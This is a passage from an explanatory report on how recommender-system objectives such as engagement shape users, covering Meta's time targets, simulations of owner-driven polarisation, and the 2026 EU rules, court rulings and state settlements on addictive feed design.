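Meta disputes the wider story. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then its vice president of global affairs, denies that the company ignores inconvenient research. He argues that some proposed fixes have worse side effects than the problem, which is surely true, but he doesn't discuss the 2018 change or Stepanov's memo. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the integrity team exists to limit the damage. A spokesman added that American partisan divisions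 had been growing since long before Facebook. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive, takes a harsher view. He told CBS News that Zuckerberg "chose to stick with the growth side of the business". The memo supports Boland's claim for this one decision. It doesn't show that Zuckerberg wanted angrier users, and the process didn't require anyone to want that.

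### Time targets in the 2026 trials

In 2026 lawyers in several American cases questioned Meta about whether it had designed its apps to keep children hooked. Some of the evidence concerns the company's targets, which matter because they influence which versions of an app a company keeps.

Meta no longer disputes that it once set goals for time spent. In a deposition for a New Mexico case, Zuckerberg called time "one of the major engagement goals" and said Meta moved to other measures around 2017 (Fortune, 2026). At a Los Angeles trial in February 2026, he testified that he had decided teams should focus on "utility and value" instead.

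The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed that jury later documents. *Takeaways*, by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, describes one in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to overtake TikTok in time spent. Another, from 2022, listed "milestones" for average daily use, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg answered that milestones are what the company expects if it does good work, not goals. According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), he called time a "proxy" for whether people find the service valuable. When Lanier suggested that people also do more of what they are addicted to, Zuckerberg agreed that this can be true but said he didn't think it applied to Instagram.

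Lanier also presented documents that he described as setting goals for the time 10-year-olds spend on Instagram, which doesn't allow children under 13. Zuckerberg replied that he didn't remember the context, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

The documents show that Meta tracked and forecast how much time users spent after it says it dropped time goals, but they don't show that it set out to addict anyone. It is more useful for a designer to know whether a version that added minutes had a better chance of launching. If it did, what the company called a milestone worked much like a goal. The experiment reviews in which teams decided what to launch would be better evidence on this than testimony about the company's philosophy.

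Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified in August for a group of states that the company's culture made it "practically impossible" to deliver features for well-being and safety (NPR, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). This is one witness's judgement, and Mosseri defended the company's record at the same trial. The states settled with Meta before the jury reached a verdict (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

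### An owner who wants to change people's opinions

So far this report has assumed that the owner wants engagement and that any change in users is a means to it. An owner might also set out to change users, for example to help a candidate.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis that builds on the user-tampering experiment, simulates such an owner. Each simulated user has a political belief on a scale from left to right, and each item has a political slant. An item can pull a user's belief towards its slant or push it away, and users may leave the service. Sparr trains one recommender with rewards designed to polarise users and another with rewards designed to depolarise them, then compares both with a random recommender, a baseline and one that isn't meant to manipulate.

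If posts can push a user's belief away as well as pull it closer, an owner who wants to steer that belief has to plan the order of the posts. Suppose a post no more than 0.3 away from a user's belief pulls it a tenth of the way towards the post, and a more distant post pushes it away. An owner who wants to move someone from 0 to 1 would fail by showing posts at 1 immediately. Posts that stay 0.3 ahead of the user would never look extreme to them, and each would move the belief by 0.03. After 24 of them the belief would have passed 0.7, close enough for posts at 1 to pull it further.

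Sparr doesn't claim that anyone does this, or that current systems could. As in the earlier simulations, the result depends on how the programmer assumed people react, and the re-ranking experiments with real users found far smaller changes in attitudes. But an owner could try to shift opinion without reinforcement learning, simply by adding a small bonus to the score of every post that favours one side. Even a shift of a fraction of a percentage point could matter in a close election.

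Facebook has run experiments on whether it can influence its users' feelings and friendships. In 2012 it varied how positive or negative the posts in people's feeds were, to see whether their own posts changed to match. Merrill and Oremus describe other experiments in which the company showed some people more often to randomly chosen friends, then checked whether the pairs stayed in touch after the boost ended. One researcher hypothesised that Facebook could make relationships closer.

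The technical remedies in earlier sections don't stop an owner who wants to steer users, because the owner can remove them. But a feed that promotes posts for their politics must sometimes rank those posts above others that the same system predicts would get more engagement. An auditor with access to both the predictions and the final order could check whether these exceptions favour one side. From outside, though, political favouritism would be hard to distinguish from a quality rule that happens to affect one side more.

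### When the owner's interest protects the user

The case for trusting owners is that they lose money if users leave. Mosseri made this argument in the Los Angeles trial, saying that it is "not good for the company, over the long run" to profit from decisions that are poor for people's well-being (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*).

*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports experiments in which Google showed different groups of search users different advertisements for long periods, then showed all the groups the same ones and compared them. People who had seen poor advertisements had learned to ignore advertisements in general. Short tests had therefore overstated what Google earned from showing more advertisements, and the company halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages.

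Later evidence points the same way. YouTube regained the watch time it lost by demoting tabloid-style videos, Facebook lost nothing measurable when it stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking, and X users in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent slightly longer on rearranged feeds. Ranking can also serve people well enough that they choose it. *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Larry Magid, a safety campaigner who advises Meta, switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and switched back.

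This protection is limited, because a change that makes people miserable can still be profitable if it drives few of them away. Suppose 5% of users leave each year, and a change to the feed raises revenue per user by 10%. Ignoring discounting, a user is worth their yearly revenue divided by their yearly chance of leaving, so the change is profitable unless departures rise above 5.5% a year. If the company discounts future income at 10% a year, it can tolerate departures of about 6.5%.

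The company also has to notice the departures. By the usual standards for experiments, detecting a rise in the yearly departure rate from 5% to 5.5% takes about 31,000 users per group if the test lasts a year. A two-week test needs about 850,000 per group because so few people leave in that time, and even that assumes the extra departures begin at once. A large platform can run either test, but it will miss the loss if it decides after two weeks using a small sample.

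Google's result also concerned an annoyance, which made people click less. A habit makes people come back more, so it would look like a success in the same long experiment. The owner's interest therefore protects users fairly well from clickbait but poorly from compulsion.

### What could hold an owner to a better objective

One remedy is to limit which measures may decide a launch. A company could rule that a gain in viewing time never counts in a version's favour, and that a version which increases regret can't launch. In the model above, a company that ignored return visits would stop selecting for h, but only if it ignored close substitutes too. For example, when Facebook moved its emphasis from time to interactions, the new measure rewarded quarrels. No published study appears to have compared companies, or teams within a company, that follow such rules with others that don't. The best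 evidence is indirect. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos would have failed a three-week test in which a fall in watch time could block a launch.

Independent sign-off would give someone whose pay doesn't depend on growth the power to stop a launch. Facebook's integrity team could find a problem and design the fix, but it needed Zuckerberg's approval to apply the fix widely. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about its flattering model but couldn't block it. The company has since promised to give such concerns weight. These cases show what happens without a veto, but they don't show that a veto works. An owner can appoint agreeable reviewers, and even outside advisers may have ties to the company. Magid, for example, sits on two of Meta's advisory councils, and Meta pays his organisation for taking part.

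A company could also publish its objective. If Facebook had done so, outsiders could have seen that a reaction counted as five likes, not "a little more" than one. Facebook has often argued that publishing such details would help people game the system, and parties did adapt their posts to the 2018 change even without seeing the weights. X's releases show that publishing weights isn't enough, because outsiders can't confirm that the company runs the published settings. Facebook's weights would also have revealed nothing about the rule in Stepanov's memo. The measures companies use to decide what to launch matter at least as much as the weights, and companies seldom disclose them.

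Users could instead choose an independent service to rank the posts a platform supplies. Bluesky already allows this, and the browser extensions in the re-ranking experiments did it without the platforms' help. Gamba and colleagues' history of ad blockers suggests two ways it can go wrong. First, a browser's maker can restrict the tools. In 2019 Google announced rules that limited how Chrome extensions could block content. Google cited security and speed, and developers disagree about how much blocking suffered, but users who want the older, more flexible tools now have to switch browsers. Second, the tools' makers can start taking money from the companies whose ads they block. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began letting "acceptable" advertisements through by default and charged large advertisers for inclusion. An independent ranker would also need income, and might take it from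 people who want their posts seen.

A subscriber pays the same fee for 10 hours of films as for 50, so the owner of a subscription service gains from the extra hours only if they make renewal more likely. Extra viewing by someone who is certain to renew earns the owner nothing, but it may be worth a lot if the viewer was about to cancel. The owner therefore still has a reason to form habits in users who are likely to leave.

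Netflix, whose subscribers took part in the experiment described earlier, shows how much a subscription service can still influence what people watch. Aridor and colleagues attribute about 80% of its 97 billion viewing hours in the first half of 2026 to recommendations. They note that Netflix mainly optimises measures other than those in their study. They also assume that people watch a recommended title only if they prefer it to doing something else, so the study can't show whether people were glad of the extra viewing or regretted it. A fairer test of subscription would randomly assign users to the same service either with advertising or for a fee, let the company tune each version separately for a year, and compare how many users in each group wished they had watched less.

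## What laws and courts require of the objective

A legislature or a court can overrule an owner who prefers a profitable objective to a better one. So far they have mostly regulated notifications, autoplay and how long a teenager can spend on an app, rather than the objective itself. Within those limits, a recommender can keep maximising comments or viewing time.

### European law in force

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to regulating the objective itself. It covers online platforms and places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

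Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design or run an interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its examples concern choices on a screen, such as repeated pop-ups about a choice the user has already made. It is debatable whether the order of a feed is part of the interface. The article also excludes practices that EU consumer and data protection law already covers, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out.

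Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders and the reasons for those parameters' relative importance. A platform can do this without publishing its weights or saying which metrics it uses to decide whether to launch a new version.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like or do. The profiled feed can remain the default, and few people change defaults. A feed without profiling can still rank posts by total comments, which is an engagement objective.

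Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require the largest platforms to assess the risks that their design, including that of their recommenders, poses to things like public debate and users' mental well-being. The platforms must then take reasonable and effective measures to reduce those risks, which can include changing the recommender. A company therefore has to examine its recommender's objective before anyone has proved that it harmed a particular person, though the articles don't prescribe what the objective should be.

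In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok should adapt the recommender. It also issued preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram in 2026. Companies can contest preliminary findings, and the Commission can impose a fine only in a final decision, of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

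The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation outright since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these conditions are met:

- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
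- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An authority doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company wanted to distort behaviour, because the effect is enough, although the word "purposefully" keeps intent partly relevant. The harm condition excludes many of the cases discussed earlier. The listener steered towards jazz by a music service has suffered no significant harm. The viewer kept up until 2 a.m. by autoplay loses an hour's sleep, which may be significant only after months of such nights, and by then it is hard to say which decision caused the harm. The ban therefore applies more easily to a chatbot that talks someone into a disastrous act than to a feed that changes people slowly.

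### Two European proposals

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November, but neither is law. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes both proposals as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The draft KIDS Act would set mandatory design rules for social networks, video platforms, games, app stores and AI chatbots. Most news coverage has been about its minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account independently, but Dreyer argues in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that this is a very small part of the draft, which has more than 40 articles. The DSA already obliges platforms to protect minors, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on that duty include adapting recommenders to reduce children's exposure to harmful content (Galissaire, 2026, *Where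 Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Those guidelines aren't binding, but the KIDS Act's rules would be.

The Digital Fairness Act would protect adults as well. Article 10 would forbid traders to run an online interface in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles the DSA's, but the rule would apply to every business with an online interface, including shops and subscription services. The Act would also include a list of banned designs, which the Commission could extend without new legislation. Regulators wouldn't need to show that a listed design had misled anyone.

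In its 2021 guidance on existing consumer law, the Commission took the view that continuing to scroll through a feed can be a commercial decision. If that interpretation carries over to Article 10, watching one more video could count as economic behaviour, and the article could apply even to a free feed.

Some critics consider the proposal too weak, and others too strict. *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (Meineck, 2026) criticises it as far too gentle with addictive mechanisms. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) notes that some of its limits would protect only minors and that one rule could become another cookie banner. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) finds many valuable ideas in it but questions its scope and coherence. Industry-friendly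 critics, discussed below, object to the idea of addictive design altogether.

### What two American juries decided

Meta lost two jury trials in March 2026. In one, in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old known as K.G.M. sued over harm to her mental health. TechDaily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits* reports that the case was about design features such as endless scroll and round-the-clock notifications, because American law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A verdict of this kind makes harmful design more expensive but doesn't specify how the company should rank content.

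The New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. It set a penalty of $375 million under the state's Unfair Practices Act, based on 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used a platform because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or who wouldn't have used it if they had been. A company could avoid this kind of liability by disclosing the risks, without changing its systems' objective.

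### The New Mexico order

A second phase of the New Mexico case, held without a jury, dealt more directly with the objective. The state argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and asked Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid to order changes. He ruled on 6 August 2026 in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

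Arvind Narayanan, whose analysis of Twitter's ranking appeared at the start of this report, testified that Meta could optimise for education or well-being, ask users more often what they value, and measure value over longer periods. The judge accepted that recommenders can be designed to do something other than maximise engagement, and found that Meta's engagement optimisation was highly likely to increase anxiety, depression and lack of sleep among teenagers.

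He then refused to order any change to the design of Meta's algorithms. He gave three reasons:

- The state's requests were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable".
- They would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business.
- They would change how Meta displays content, and so would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

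The second reason rests on an analogy that Meta's lawyers proposed. A court can order a polluting factory to stop its emissions but can't close it or take over production. The judge treated the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as its pollution, and likened changing the algorithm to putting the factory into receivership. But governments often make factories change a process that pollutes, and an objective seems more like a process than a product. The analogy could therefore have supported ordering at least a narrow change to the ranking.

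Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, reports that the state had also wanted Meta to remove infinite scroll and autoplay. The judge declined, because these features too affect how content appears and Meta's competitors would have kept them. He did order Meta to do the following for users under 18 in New Mexico:

- Stop most push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days.
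- Hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them.
- Limit use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.
- Never recommend a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it.

The last requirement does restrict the recommender, because it rules out one kind of output however much engagement the system predicts from it. Anyone with access to the recommendations can check compliance. A designer could state other limits in the same way, for example that predicted comments must have no weight in ranking a minor's feed. That would answer the complaint about vagueness but not the one about free speech.

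Meta must also pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. Source NM reports that Meta will appeal and that the state's attorney general expects the appeal to take "months, if not years". *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) adds that Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures.

### Meta's settlement with the states

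The largest settlement came less than three weeks later. It ended a federal test trial of four states' claims in the trial's second week (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026). Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined it (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. New Mexico already had its own judgment, and Florida's attorney general refused to join because he thought the terms too weak, according to a report on the Free Speech Center's website.

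Some reports from that day describe the agreement as still awaiting court approval, but PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) confirms that the judge signed it on 26 August. Meta has six months to change its products, until about the end of February 2027.

The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* says that minors will be limited to a combined two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, with compulsory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. Meta must also block overnight use by default. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that the settlement also includes hidden like counts, a ban on cosmetic surgery filters, an optional feed without personalisation, and an independent auditor with wide access to information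 and the right to talk to the attorneys general.

None of these terms changes what the default feed maximises. The optional feed comes closest, but a teenager has to choose it. The daily limit removes the reward for keeping someone beyond two hours, but not the reward for each extra minute before that. Instagram's "milestone" for 2026 was an average of 46 minutes a day, so a user at that average could more than double their time before reaching the limit.

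The pauses may do more, even though they don't alter the objective. In the model of a user with two selves, content with a moreishness of 0.9 keeps the impulsive self scrolling for nine unwanted items on average. If a pause always came three items into this phase and returned control to the deliberate self, the average would fall to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.4 items. The company would then gain much less by making its content more moreish. Real pauses won't be so well timed, and the friendly bedtime videos in China increased late-night use. Someone should therefore test these pauses for months before relying on them.

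The payments are designed to extend the settlement's terms to Meta's rivals. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) explains that Meta will pay $12 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar penalties and restrictions. This condition addresses one of Judge Biedscheid's worries, that a limit on one company would send teenagers to another. Meta (2026) made the same point when it called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the measures.

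The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) welcomes the protections but objects that Meta still sells young people's attention to advertisers. It estimates the cost at about $1.7 billion a year, roughly ten days of Meta's profit. The privacy group EPIC also wants action on Meta's data practices and notes that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

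### Is a ranked feed protected speech?

California has gone further by regulating what information a feed may use. Its law SB 976 defines addictive feeds as personalised streams built from a user's past behaviour. Platforms may not send these feeds to minors without a parent's verifiable consent (Stanciuc, 2026, *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*). The law also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day, and from 2027 platforms must assess whether a user is a minor.

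This definition avoids any argument about what is medically addictive. It also removes the data a recommender would need to find an individual teenager's weaknesses. But like the DSA's feed without profiling, it still allows an engagement objective, such as ranking posts by total comments.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube argue that arranging a feed is speech. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated platforms' content moderation as protected expression but left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the key parts of SB 976 while the case continues, because he thought the companies were unlikely to win. He reasoned that banning posts about self-harm expresses a value, whereas a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived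 interests".

The mirror is a poor description of these systems, because people at the company choose the weights and the feed can change the interests it is supposed to reflect. Judge Davila's conclusion may still be right, since choosing a weight to increase use of an app doesn't necessarily express an opinion about the posts.

By his reasoning, the more a feed ranks by values such as accuracy, compassion or approval across political groups, the more it resembles an editor's work. A government might therefore be able to restrict ranking purely by engagement but not require a company to adopt a particular better objective. A company could also seek legal protection by adding a few editorial rules to an engagement ranking, and most large platforms already have such rules.

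Courts have used nearly opposite reasoning to allow claims despite Section 230. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm promoted a "blackout challenge" video to her. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok from certain claims, because the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity and not only a user's post. This reasoning helps plaintiffs overcome Section 230 but strengthens the company's free speech defence. Describing the feed as only a reflection of what users want weakens that defence but makes Section 230 harder to overcome.

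Nevada's Supreme Court avoided this conflict in a 2025 case about TikTok by treating the state's claim as one about the duty to provide a reasonably safe app. That approach works well for features such as endless scroll, but less well for the ranking, where the alleged defect is the choice of which posts to show.

Judges disagree about whether the law can require platforms to hide like counts. Judge Biedscheid thought like counts were among the features least connected with content, so he could order Meta to hide them. But in 2025, a federal appeals court had blocked the part of SB 976 that required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, because it considered that rule a restriction on speech.

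### Vague definitions and age checks

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, argues that "addictive design" is a made-up category. It says that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, and that defining addictive features as those that lead to "compulsive" or "excessive" use could include books and television. Gripping novels do keep people up late, so a rule would be wrong to treat long use as proof of harm, just as a company would be wrong to treat it as proof of satisfaction.

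Regulators could answer this by measuring whether people use a service more than they want to. They could ask users the next day whether they regret a session, or count how many accept an offered limit on their future use. The smartphone users in the experiment described earlier chose to limit their own screen time, whereas people rarely want a device that limits how late they can read novels. Judge Biedscheid ruled that the design made it hard for many teenagers to stop, without settling the medical dispute over what to call the result.

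A rule for minors works only if a company knows which users are minors, and thirteen-year-olds seldom have a driving licence or bank record to prove their age. Federal law restricts the collection of data from children under 13, so the judge concluded that he couldn't order Meta to collect it, even to establish their age. He adopted Meta's proposals, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient". The law professor Peter Ormerod told Huamani and Schuettler that age verification can protect privacy but "is not easy". In Europe, Kulbatzki and Müller (2026), in *Konsultation zum EU Kids Act*, report objections from industry associations and campaigners to the KIDS Act's compulsory age checks and its overlap with existing law.

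The Center for Digital Democracy also objects that Meta's own systems will decide who counts as a child, and Meta has a commercial interest in the result. The center would make companies responsible for what a system does when its outputs reach large numbers of minors, whatever the companies claim to know about each user. Rules that cover everyone, such as the DSA's duty to reduce risks, don't depend on age checks, and they also cover adults who regret watching until 2 a.m.

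### Proving what an objective caused

In New Mexico, the state had to prove that Meta's platforms contributed substantially to a mental health crisis. The state's expert Zachary Ward estimated that 21% of New Mexico's 11-to-17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies don't definitively establish causation, but the judge found their approach too narrow. Under New Mexico law, a cause only has to be a significant link in bringing about the harm, so it didn't matter that poverty, violence and other apps also contributed.

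Ward's estimate covers social media as a whole, and the judge's findings don't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of having the app at all. The objective would be responsible for all 21% of the cases if a chronological feed would have been harmless, but for only about 5% if that feed would have caused three-quarters as much harm. A court could hold Meta liable without knowing the objective's share of the harm, but it would need to know that share before ordering a new objective and expecting teenagers to benefit.

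A legislature can ban a practice without requiring proof of harm in each case, as California did. Or it can give the company the first duty to assess the risk, as the DSA does, since the company has the data and can run the experiments.

Courts could also produce the missing evidence. Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to maintain its data-sharing programmes for researchers and let university oversight boards, not Meta, decide which researchers qualify. These data are useful, but a year-long randomised comparison would show much more about the ranking's effects. A court could order Meta to give a random group of consenting users a feed without engagement predictions, and to let independent researchers survey them and users who keep the usual feed about sleep, mood and regret. The settlement's auditor might be able to examine the comparisons that Meta already runs, if the promised access includes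 them.

### The rules and rulings in December 2026

| Rule or ruling | What it reaches | Who must prove what | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 25, 27 and 38 | Interfaces, disclosure of ranking parameters, and an optional feed without profiling | The regulator must show a breach | Law |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | The objective, as one source of risk | The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks; the Commission must show that they failed to | Law |
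| Commission findings on TikTok, and on Facebook and Instagram | For TikTok, the recommender as well as scrolling, autoplay and notifications | The Commission must establish a breach in a final decision | Preliminary findings, 2026 |
| AI Act ban on manipulation | Any AI technique that meets the conditions, but not the objective as such | The authority must show distorted decisions and actual or likely significant harm | Law since February 2025 |
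| KIDS Act | Design of services for minors, minimum age and age checks | Platforms would have to establish users' ages | Proposal, September 2026 |
| Digital Fairness Act | Manipulative interfaces and addictive design | The regulator would have to show likely manipulation, except for listed practices | Proposal, November 2026 |
| Los Angeles verdict | Damages for harmful design features | The plaintiff had to show that the design harmed her | Jury verdict, March 2026 |
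| New Mexico verdict | Misleading statements about risks | The state had to show that Meta misled users | Jury verdict, March 2026 |
| New Mexico order | Notifications, like counts, hours of use and some recommended contacts; no change of objective | The state had to show that Meta contributed substantially to the harm | Court order, August 2026; Meta said it would appeal |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Hours, pauses, notifications, like counts and an optional feed without personalisation | No further proof of harm; an auditor checks compliance | Court-approved, August 2026; product changes due by about the end of February 2027 |
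| California's SB 976 | Personal data used to rank minors' feeds, and hours of use | The state must show a breach, but not that the feed caused harm | Law; judge refused to block key parts in August 2026; challenge continuing at that time |
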